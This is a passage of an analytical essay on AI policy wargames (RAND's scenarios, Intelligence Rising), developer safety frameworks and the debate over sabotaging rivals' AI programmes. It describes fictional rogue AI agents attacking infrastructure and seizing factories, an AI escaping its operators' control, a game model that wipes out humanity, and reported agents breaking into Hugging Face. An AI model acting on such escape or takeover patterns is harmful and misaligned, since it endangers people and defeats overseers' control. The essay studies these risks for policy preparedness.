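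The players also didn't know much of what they would have needed to apply the model. They couldn't say who was responsible, so they had no good value for h. They had no reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do, which made it hard to estimate how quickly the remaining access would vanish or how much a strike would achieve. They also didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. They feared a lasting shift in power, but it might have lasted only a month if an American developer was that close to a similar system. V also has to include the harm from Chinese retaliation after a correct strike, which could make V negative. In that case it makes no sense to strike now or later, however quickly the access is disappearing.

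These results are somewhat at odds with the experiment by Schneider and colleagues, which found little sign that teams used nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them. This could be because a cyber operation is a much smaller step than a nuclear strike, and because the RAND players were watching their access disappear, while the teams in the experiment knew only that their weapons might fail. The experiment also included teams without the vulnerability for comparison. In RAND's scenario, the whole committee learned in the opening briefing that it was losing access, so every player had the main premise of a "use it or lose it" argument before the discussion began. A useful variation would tell some groups about LING MAO but leave American access to Chinese networks intact. If those groups also called for sabotage, the loss of access probably wouldn't be the main reason.

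Players also said repeatedly that governments need playbooks before a crisis like this one, covering how to protect critical infrastructure, manage economic disruption and coordinate with allies. This finding is more modest than the players' appetite for sabotage, but probably more reliable, because a plan for keeping banks running is useful whether or not the players were right about China.

### When the right response depends on the culprit

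Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows the danger of misjudging the culprit even more clearly. The first turn begins after cyberattacks on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems have killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with similar attacks reported around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attacks. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

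Smith and colleagues report on four runs that began in spring 2025, with players ranging from former senior officials to junior analysts. Before they knew who was responsible, players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response that headed off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. But if AI agents were responsible, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. Players saw that they couldn't do both, because a government rushing forces towards Taiwan is in a poor position to ask Beijing to cooperate closely on network security.

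The same problem exists in Cyber Surprise, where an AI outside its operators' control is one of the possible culprits. If so, sabotage could damage relations with the government whose engineers know the system best. That damage is part of C, the harm of a mistaken strike in the "use it or lose it" calculation above, so an adviser who considers only diplomatic embarrassment will set C far too low.

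Players in Robot Insurgency looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, they also said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against rogue agents, and that setting up a back channel to Beijing in advance would help. A committee could take these measures before the dispute over China is settled, while it waits for better evidence.

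Attribution was also slow in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), which covers seven runs about a Chinese influence campaign that leads to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The agreement between scenarios carries limited weight because two of them made attribution difficult by design. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and Cyber Surprise gave players inconclusive evidence. The scenarios are more informative about how that difficulty affects a committee, whose members end up with plans that would undermine each other.

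### What the format gains and gives up

The format's greatest advantage is that it needs few people and little time. By October 2025 RAND had held 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who writes for RAND's centre on AGI. That is about 27 player hours per run, or 13 to 14 people for two hours each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten runs with 119 participants on a scenario about an AI-designed virus. The format has also been used in Europe. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios, and the exercises about the fictional FlowGPT model used the format with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

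A senior official can fit a two-hour session with no homework into a working day. If the exercise took a week, the organisers would probably have to settle for people with fewer responsibilities, and they would be able to run it far fewer times.

Each run takes few resources, and RAND has mostly used this to cover more subjects. Its 52 runs were spread over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each, which is too few to show how often groups choose a given response. If all 52 had used the same scenario, split evenly between two versions of the briefing, they would have been roughly enough to detect a very large difference in responses. Schneider and colleagues' whole experiment took at most about 1,740 player hours, not much more than RAND had used by then. RAND's choice is reasonable if the aim is to find out what could go wrong in many kinds of crisis, but a large total number of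 runs shouldn't give anyone more confidence in the result of a particular scenario.

Changes between runs make outcomes even harder to compare. Smith and colleagues made small adjustments to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action as they gained experience, and the 1995 exercise also changed from run to run. Such revisions are good practice for a designer who wants a better discussion, but they mean that the fourth group may have responded to a slightly different problem from the first.

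The format also has no live opponent. In Two Moonshots, a group can recommend an offer to Beijing, but nobody in the room is assigned to accept it, reject it or use the talks to gain time. Much of the disagreement between players is about how China would react to an American crash programme or concession, and the exercise doesn't give them even an invented reaction. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game about relations between states and how national leaders make decisions as they bring AGI into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. Such a game is better for studying reactions, but it can't reproduce the meeting in which one government decides what to do.

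Another limitation is that players start from courses of action that somebody else has written. This is realistic, since staffs prepare options for real committees, and it saves a lot of time in a two-hour meeting. Players can also go beyond the list. But a list affects what people discuss, and it can turn the designers' ideas into apparent findings. In the 1995 exercise, for example, the designers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems, procedures and incentives that would keep the country running during a serious attack. Players found it very attractive, although they weren't sure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues later recommended studying whether it was feasible. The players' approval is evidence about the idea, but not about whether they would have thought of it themselves or preferred an alternative that wasn't on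 the list.

Two turns are also too few to show most consequences. A crash programme to build data centres would take many months to produce results, and the second turn of Robot Insurgency comes only a week after the first. At the end, players reassess their first decision after hearing bad news that would have arrived whatever they had chosen. They may then conclude that their restraint failed, or that they should have used more force. The facilitator can reduce this risk by asking whether the decision was sensible given what the group knew at the time. Players can fairly use the new facts to reconsider what information they should have asked for, but not to conclude that a different response would have worked.

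RAND answers most of these criticisms by saying that its goal is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". By this he means identifying the decisions, capabilities and playbooks that governments might need. Mitre likewise says that RAND wants to help the government think through its choices and trade-offs in advance. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues for planning ahead because policymakers have often been able to see the forces behind a coming shock, failed to plan for its worst forms, and then had to scramble when it arrived.

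This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows whether China will launch a $200 billion programme, because a government that works out who has the authority to call an AI company's chief executive in an emergency will benefit in many crises that RAND didn't anticipate. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about consequences. Being prepared means having a response that works, and a list of what players wanted doesn't show that any item on it would help. RAND's web page on the games also says that they can "test strategies". That is a larger claim than Girven's, and two fixed turns without an opponent can't support it.

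Smith and colleagues have plans that would make the format more like a test. They may run Robot Insurgency again with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or with a scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. They may also ask players to criticise a finished playbook. If groups with fast attribution agreed on a response within the hour while groups without it remained divided over China, RAND would have some evidence that attribution helps a committee decide. To find out whether the decision was good, it would still need someone to play the rival and respond.

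## Playing out a race between governments and companies

In Intelligence Rising, some players act for the rival, so a team that offers a deal or launches an attack finds out how the other side responds. The game grew out of free-form role-play exercises that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version with set roles and rules for research, developed after more than 30 events. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a full game takes four to five hours, which is long enough for players to face the consequences of their earlier decisions.

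The Biden White House tried something similar. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Adviser, began planning for AGI in 2022 with meetings in the Situation Room. He explains in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other. The details are classified, so Intelligence Rising is a much better source on what happens when both sides can move.

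### How the game works

Players usually form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the 2019 version, each government team had a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and the head of its AI lab.

A turn covers about two years and starts with negotiation. The teams then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out the results of all the moves at once. Each team gets two policy actions per turn, which the players describe in their own words. A government could ban chip exports, and a company could open a research hub in Africa. An American team that uses both actions to try to win an election has none left for AI that turn.

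Teams also divide their research capacity between projects, which they choose from a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. In the later, online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The last of the tree's four levels leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can also develop products and capabilities along the way, such as a tool that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. Many of these create "concerns", harmful side effects that somebody has to deal with. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and has typically fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

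A team can keep its research or policy actions secret, and the facilitator then resolves them privately. The facilitator decides whether an action works using the team's budget and its scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. Dice rolls decide many other outcomes. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research capacity it put into a project. If teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each of them whether it will comply, and cheating is harder if they have put effort into verification. At the end, every team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls to find out whether its system is safe.

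### A turn from behind

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how these rules fit together. Chinese spies have discovered that Alphabet is one breakthrough away from the final level. Alphabet has six units of research capacity on the project. Each unit rolls a six-sided die, and a six is a breakthrough, so Alphabet has a 67 per cent chance (1 − (5/6)⁶) of finishing this turn. Tencent needs two breakthroughs and has four units, which gives it a 13 per cent chance.

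The Chinese teams consider four responses:

- Faster research. Tencent moves two more units onto the project from its safety research.
- Theft. China tries to copy Alphabet's work, including any breakthrough from this turn. Each side rolls a die and adds its cyber power, which is 5 for China and 4 for Alphabet. China needs the higher total and has a 58 per cent chance of getting it.
- Attack. China sabotages Alphabet's data centres, with the same 58 per cent chance of success. If the sabotage works, Alphabet rolls only three dice.
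- A deal. Both companies agree to stop work on the final level for this turn, although Alphabet might secretly carry on.

| Choice | Alphabet reaches the final level | Tencent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 67% | 13% |
| Faster research | 67% | 26% |
| Theft | 67% | 47% |
| Attack | 52% | 13% |
| Deal, if Tencent complies | 67% × the chance that Alphabet cheats | 0% |

If China mainly wants to stop Alphabet this turn, the deal is better than the attack unless Alphabet is more than about 79 per cent likely to cheat. If China wants a system of its own, theft is the best choice. China has two policy actions, so it can publicly sign the deal and secretly attempt the theft. Alphabet's players know this, which gives them a reason to cheat too.

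The Chinese players also have to choose without knowing how well Alphabet has defended itself. If the American government and Alphabet have used an action to pool their cyber power, raising the defence from 4 to 7, the theft has only a 17 per cent chance of working.

By using theft to catch up, Tencent would also make a disaster more likely for everybody, including itself. Each team that deploys a system makes its own safety roll, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system is 70 per cent likely to be safe, the world survives two deployments only 49 per cent of the time.

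### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. They relied mostly on the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in a form about what happened for only 17 of the games. Each facilitator separately listed recurring patterns and lessons, and a researcher who hadn't run any of the games then helped them group the lists. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say most patterns happened "often" or "in most games", but don't give counts.

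Espionage was one of the most common actions. Governments and companies stole model weights and research secrets, and teams that had done well throughout the game often learned near the end that someone had copied their work. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in research while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc that was behind in research had the most to gain from theft and was also best able to carry it out.

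The blocs nearly always followed national lines. The Chinese government and its company tended to act together, while American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. A few games included nuclear strikes. In around a third of the most recent ones, competition over chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Interruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI development without stopping it.

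Players rarely agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. When they did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected. Deals negotiated in the last turns, under time pressure, mostly failed to satisfy both governments. Games that went well tended to involve early cooperation, or a pause in development before anyone reached the final level.

However, once teams had radically transformative AI ready, none delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games. This is compatible with the earlier pauses, because the teams that paused were still developing their systems and had less to give up.

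The facilitators also proposed an agreement that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy, whoever won the race. In the game, governments attacked partly because they feared living permanently under a rival's AI and its values, even when the rival had taken safety seriously. The agreement might remove some of that fear. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognize that the winner could break its promise, and they think a credible agreement would need safeguards in the AI systems themselves and inspections of some of a state's most secret technology. Specialists can examine the idea outside the game, as with Schelling's kerosene.

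### Would nobody really wait?

Suppose that 43 independent groups each had one chance to delay. If the true rate of delay is p, the chance that none delays is (1 − p)⁴³, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 6.7 per cent. Even under these generous assumptions, a result of no delays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, or one group in 15 (a one-sided 95 per cent bound).

The groups were not independent, because the same three facilitators ran all the games and regularly compared notes, and most players came from circles already interested in AI. If the 43 games held only as much information as ten independent ones (ten is an invented figure), the bound would rise to 26 per cent. The bound also rises a little because the facilitators didn't offer the choice in every game.

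The incentives are a bigger problem, and no statistical correction can remove them. The online version has formal victory conditions, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among the rules behind the companies' rush to finish. Say that a team puts the chance that its system is safe at p now and at p′ after another turn of safety research, and that r is the chance that a rival deploys first in the meantime. If the team cares only about winning with a safe system, it should wait when:

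(1 − r) × p′ > p

If another turn would raise the chance of safety from 70 to 90 per cent, the team should wait only if r is below about 22 per cent. In the last turn it should never wait, because it has no later turn in which to deploy. Teams often reached the final level in that turn, so many faced the choice when the rules gave them the least reason to wait. They also had little to lose personally, and some may have wanted to see how the story ended.

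The result still has some value because an unsafe system could make every player lose, and many players knew the arguments for caution before the game. TIME's reporter watched a game in Paris in which nobody spent anything on safety research during a turn that brought human-level AI within reach. The moderator warned the 12 players that continuing this way would eventually lead to a catastrophe. One team later deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

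Organisers could test how much the rules discouraged waiting by changing them for some groups. They could keep the number of turns secret, so that waiting might pay off, or give every team credit when anyone deploys a safe system. If players still never waited, it would be much harder to dismiss the finding as a product of the rules.

At least one real company has since slowed down. OpenAI announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)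 that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company also slowed Astra's release.

This doesn't refute the finding from the games. OpenAI was still training and testing, so its pause is closer to the earlier pauses that players sometimes chose, and two weeks would not show up in a two-year turn. But it shows that a game with only whole-turn delays leaves out the kind of caution that is easiest for a competitive company. OpenAI also had a written policy that committed it to pausing at the Critical level, whereas players in the game have to come up with such restraint themselves.

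Other developers didn't necessarily follow OpenAI in slowing down. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research says that slowing down voluntarily worsens a company's position in the race, which is much the same as the lesson of the game.

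### What the rules may have produced

Some of the study's other findings mainly reflect what the designers believed. Governments in the game are slow and reactive, but the designers intentionally made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. American governments find it harder than China to nationalise their AI companies, partly because the facilitator makes them pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts. American elections disrupt long-term plans in a game where dice can change the government every second turn. The rules also usually require a dice roll to decide whether humanity survives, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues find it unacceptable that survival so often depends on one.

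The designers also deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to show players that it might outrun their expectations and partly to keep world politics recognisable. To their chagrin, the faster pace proved surprisingly accurate. This counts in their favour as forecasters, but it doesn't show that their assumptions about politics are equally good.

Players' choices are more informative when the rules left them open or discouraged them. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and Tencent as separate teams, but their players spent most turns planning together at the same table without being told to. Players also portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Neither result follows from the rules, but both could come from the mostly Western players' existing views of China.

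Defections are harder to classify because the players decide whether to cheat, but a facilitator who privately asks each team whether it would like to may give them the idea. A fairer version could drop the question and require a team that wants to cheat to use one of its two policy actions to do so.

Formal victory conditions are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the racing. In the 2019 version, which predates them, Avin and colleagues found that in almost all games players still put everything they could into more advanced technologies, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The technology tree might be part of the explanation, since players who see an empty box at the next level may want to fill it. Avin and colleagues had run only a few games with the tree by then, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

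The largest weakness of the study, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, is that the three facilitators also designed the game, supplied the evidence and helped write the paper. They admit that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They also differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system, which affects the most important roll in the game. The game includes start-ups only as outside shocks, although small companies have produced many of the leading models. The researchers would like other teams to build their own games about AI and compare results. If a group that expected slow progress and cautious companies designed a game and still saw runners-up attack, that would be better evidence for this behaviour than another 43 runs of the existing game.

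The game is also meant to teach. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That is a legitimate aim for a teaching game, but it is also a reason to be careful with the results, because a run that ends in disaster serves this aim better than one in which everybody waits.

### When a developer's competitor moves ahead

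Company teams in Intelligence Rising make up their safety policies during the game. Real developers have published theirs, and at least two have written down how a competitor's progress could change what they do.

In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Critics objected to this clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The clause may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September,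 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate the company's models and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Anthropic has moved away from commitments that apply regardless of what its competitors do. The policy it replaced in February 2026 included a commitment to pause development, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and an appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors.

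| Developer | Situation | What it has said it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
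| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here roughly means that Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

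Anthropic's commitments to delay apply when it is clearly ahead or when all its relevant competitors are careful. Neither covers the situation in most of these exercises, where a competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to. OpenAI's clause allows it to change its own requirements when a competitor is careless. Neither company's clause therefore requires it to wait in the situation where players in Intelligence Rising behave worst.

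### Putting a clause to the test

OpenAI's clause suits an evaluation game because its four conditions provide a standard for judging the players. In a rough sketch of such a game, six people play the company's chief executive and its heads of research, safety, security, legal affairs and communications. On Monday morning, a competitor releases a model that is very good at cyberattacks and whose safeguards, according to early reports, are easy to get around. The company has a similar model that it could release in two weeks without a planned safeguard or in ten weeks with it. On each day of game time, the players can request more evidence, either from an unreliable internal test that takes a day or from a thorough outside evaluation that takes a week.

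Another team plays the competitor and can fix its safeguards, release something else or criticise the company in public. The early reports are correct in half of the runs and wrong in the rest, where a thorough evaluation would show that the competitor's safeguards are about as good as the company's own.

The organisers then check whether the players confirmed the change in risk before they adjusted anything, and whether they wrote a public statement or let the lawyers talk them out of it. They also check who assessed the overall risk, whether that person could have stopped the release, and whether the remaining safeguards were in fact better than the competitor's. One run could expose a gap in the company's procedures, but comparing the two halves would probably take dozens of runs. If groups loosened their safeguards equally often whether or not the reports were true, the promise to confirm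 the facts first would be having little effect on their decisions.

The players should also be able to rewrite the policy during the game, because that is one of the most likely responses to pressure. Anthropic replaced its commitments in February 2026, and OpenAI announced its rewrite just as one of its models was approaching the highest level in the framework, though both companies may have had good reasons.

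A larger version could give several company teams the same clause. Each could honestly conclude that its adjustment adds little to the risk, since a dangerous model is already available. If each company considers an increase under 5 per cent too small to matter, three companies that each add 4 per cent would together raise the risk by about 12 per cent without breaking their own rules (these numbers are also invented). The players might notice this and agree on a common minimum. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for roughly this kind of joint action, with government support, to keep safety in step with capabilities.

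It is unclear whether any developer has published an exercise like this. Anthropic's appendix doesn't mention rehearsing its commitments, and OpenAI's four conditions don't include a rehearsal. A developer could run the small version in an afternoon with the people who would make the decision. It would have good reasons to keep some results private, especially any that showed competitors how to make it lower its safeguards, but it could publish the scenario and say which conditions its staff failed to meet.

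## Testing sabotage and preventive attack against a rival's programme

In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked the leader, and many players in Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage the Chinese system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the prospect of such attacks could keep the peace, but three RAND researchers replied in the same month that a balance built on such threats could be highly unstable. RAND has since built a game, Breakwater, to explore when competitors in an AI race would attack each other's programmes.

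### The case for threatening sabotage

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence on its own would endanger its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone's survival would be at risk, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, using methods from covert interference with training to physical damage to data centres. Because every state can foresee this, they reason, none would make the attempt.

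Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, maintaining the arrangement requires clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure and data centres built away from cities.

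Several steps in this argument could fail separately, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives reasons for and against them. For example, China can respond to an American project only if it notices in time. It probably would if the final advance took months or years, but it might not if the advance came from an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms. IAPS would find such a breakthrough surprising, given how steady progress has been. It also doubts that an early superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, partly because a country can cut its command systems off from outside networks. If those weapons stayed usable, the leader would gain less from superintelligence, and its rivals would have less reason to attack.

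### Why the critics expect instability

The RAND reply was *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later went over the reply's main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A country might also reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it, and then use it to block the attack. Each side would be watching the other with near-paranoid intensity, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the possible result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

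The comparison with nuclear weapons also has problems. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. A training run somewhat larger than the last one is much more ambiguous. Mazarr adds that Cold War peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless, whereas under MAIM each side is supposed to strike first.

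A rough calculation shows why an unclear red line is dangerous. Suppose that both governments review the evidence about each other every month, and that each review has a 2 per cent chance of causing a mistaken attack. Over five years and 120 reviews, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91 per cent. If the chance of error were 0.1 per cent per review, it would still be about 11 per cent. These error rates are invented, and real reviews would not be independent of each other, but the threat has to work for as long as the race lasts, so small risks can add up.

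*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks the MAIM proposal against the standard conditions for deterrence. The country making the threat has to communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to penalising anyone who crosses it. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Deterrence also depends on how much damage an attack would do, so a threat that everyone believes can still fail. For example, if lasting dominance is worth 100 to a country that would otherwise be sure to win the race, and its rival is certain to attack with an even chance of success, racing is still worth 50 on average. The attack would have to do more than 50 in other damage for holding back to be the better choice.

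Two of the RAND objections are in tension. If neither country can do much harm to the other's programme, leaders have little reason to be ready to attack at short notice. Both objections can hold if leaders overestimate what sabotage can achieve, or if they would settle for a delay. The two sides may also have different targets in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "the relative ease of sabotaging" a dangerous project, which could mean a single training run, while the critics are thinking of a country's whole AI industry.

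Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not they adopted MAIM, because no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They therefore focus on putting the right stabilising measures in place. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks that governments could simply decline to adopt MAIM. It is less helpful on false alarms, because the transparency that would reduce them depends on cooperation between countries that are preparing to sabotage each other.

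Mazarr prefers an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. The proposal relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to act. He admits that leaders who expected a sudden jump might still be tempted to attack.

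### What an attack decision depends on

Karl Mueller, one of the three critics, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that deterrence depends less on how close a country is to AGI than on how close leaders believe it to be, and on what they expect to follow. For example, Chinese leaders might not want to attack even if they thought the Americans were about to win. They could spy on American research, follow closely behind and expect to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private company.

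A simple formula shows how much can depend on such beliefs. An attack looks worthwhile when:

p × s × L > C

Suppose p is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain lasting dominance, s is the chance that sabotage prevents this, L is the loss averted if it does, and C is the expected harm from escalation. With invented values of s = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 20, sabotage averts an expected loss of 50 × p and causes an expected harm of 20, so it is the better choice only if p is above 0.4.

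An adviser should oppose the attack if they put the chance of lasting dominance at 35 per cent, but support it if they put the chance at 45 per cent. An intelligence agency probably could not estimate this chance to within ten percentage points. But the designer of a game has to describe it somehow in the briefing, and even a phrase such as "probably permanent" suggests a value well above 40 per cent. If most groups then recommend sabotage, the organisers have learned that players can follow the implications of a briefing, but very little about whether sabotage is a good idea.

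The other values matter as much as p, and a briefing can suggest those too:

| Situation | s | L | C | Attack looks worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Deniable attack that will probably fail | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Large, open attack | 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Original attack, but dominance would do less harm | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 0.80 |

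The deniable attack has only a one in ten chance of working, but it is the most tempting of the four options because the attacker loses so little by trying. Mueller warns that defences that make an attack likely to fail don't deter much when an attempt takes little effort or risk, and that some ways of attacking an AI programme would need very few resources. A game that lets players choose only between a missile strike and doing nothing would leave out the option they are most likely to choose.

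The last row reflects an argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who wrote another chapter of the volume edited at RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He expects that AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable or provide a perfect defence against one. A country with AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and its power to coerce that rival would be limited. Players who accept this should use a much lower L. But even if Fearon is right, leaders may attack if they wrongly believe that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence.

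Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups, which affect different terms in the formula. A country can protect its programme by hiding, hardening or duplicating facilities, which lowers s. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises C only if it can work out who attacked. Or it can reassure the rival by sharing information or technology, which lowers the rival's estimate of p or L. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak points. The threat of retaliation is hardest to make credible against limited, deniable attacks, which are also the cheapest to launch.

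The formula compares an attack only with doing nothing, although a government could instead spend the money on its own defences, as Frelinger and Mueller would prefer. It also ignores how the target might respond. A country that survives sabotage may move its programme somewhere more secret and work faster, which would raise p the next time its rival does the calculation. An organiser can find out how players deal with this only if the game lets the target respond.

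### Breakwater and Tsunami

RAND designed the game Breakwater around preventive attacks, including cyberattacks and the use of military force. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists three questions the game is meant to shed light on: under what conditions competitors might resort to such attacks to slow a rival's progress, how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect their strategy and risk tolerance, and what tends to stabilise or destabilise the competition as it unfolds.

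RAND describes the results from Breakwater so far as "initial observations and hypotheses from early plays". The observations record what some players did, and the hypotheses are proposed explanations or guesses about what other players would do. At this stage Breakwater is mostly a system exploration game in Bartels's sense, and the hypotheses are useful mainly for deciding what to test next.

The question about beliefs would be the easiest to test. In an alternative conditions game, half the groups would hear that experts expect AGI within a year, and the other half that experts expect it in ten years. The question about conditions is harder because there are too many possible conditions to test them all, though early plays can help to narrow them down. For the question about stability, the organisers would need to watch how one side's moves change the other's over several turns, since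 a policy that one country adopts to calm tensions may look to its rival like preparation for war.

Breakwater can't show whether sabotage would work in reality, because the rules or an umpire decide whether it succeeds in the game. It can still provide evidence of how people behave given certain odds of success, and an organiser could repeat the game with different odds to see whether the behaviour changes.

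RAND's earlier game, Tsunami, covers the deployment of AGI as well as its development, so players also have to consider what a country does with the technology once it has it. RAND wrote up lessons about how nations might behave and about how to design such games, and says that Tsunami is meant to "begin illuminating" the forces involved.

What happens after AGI arrives matters to the debate about sabotage because the loss L depends on it. Advisers have much less to fear if they expect the winner to share medicines and trade normally than if they expect it to dictate terms. A game can bring out which of these futures players expect and what would change their minds. Neither a game nor written analysis can measure the loss itself. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists and applies what it calls "informed speculation", based on history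 and current US-China competition. In a game based on similar assumptions, another team could at least challenge the speculation.

### What the formal models assume

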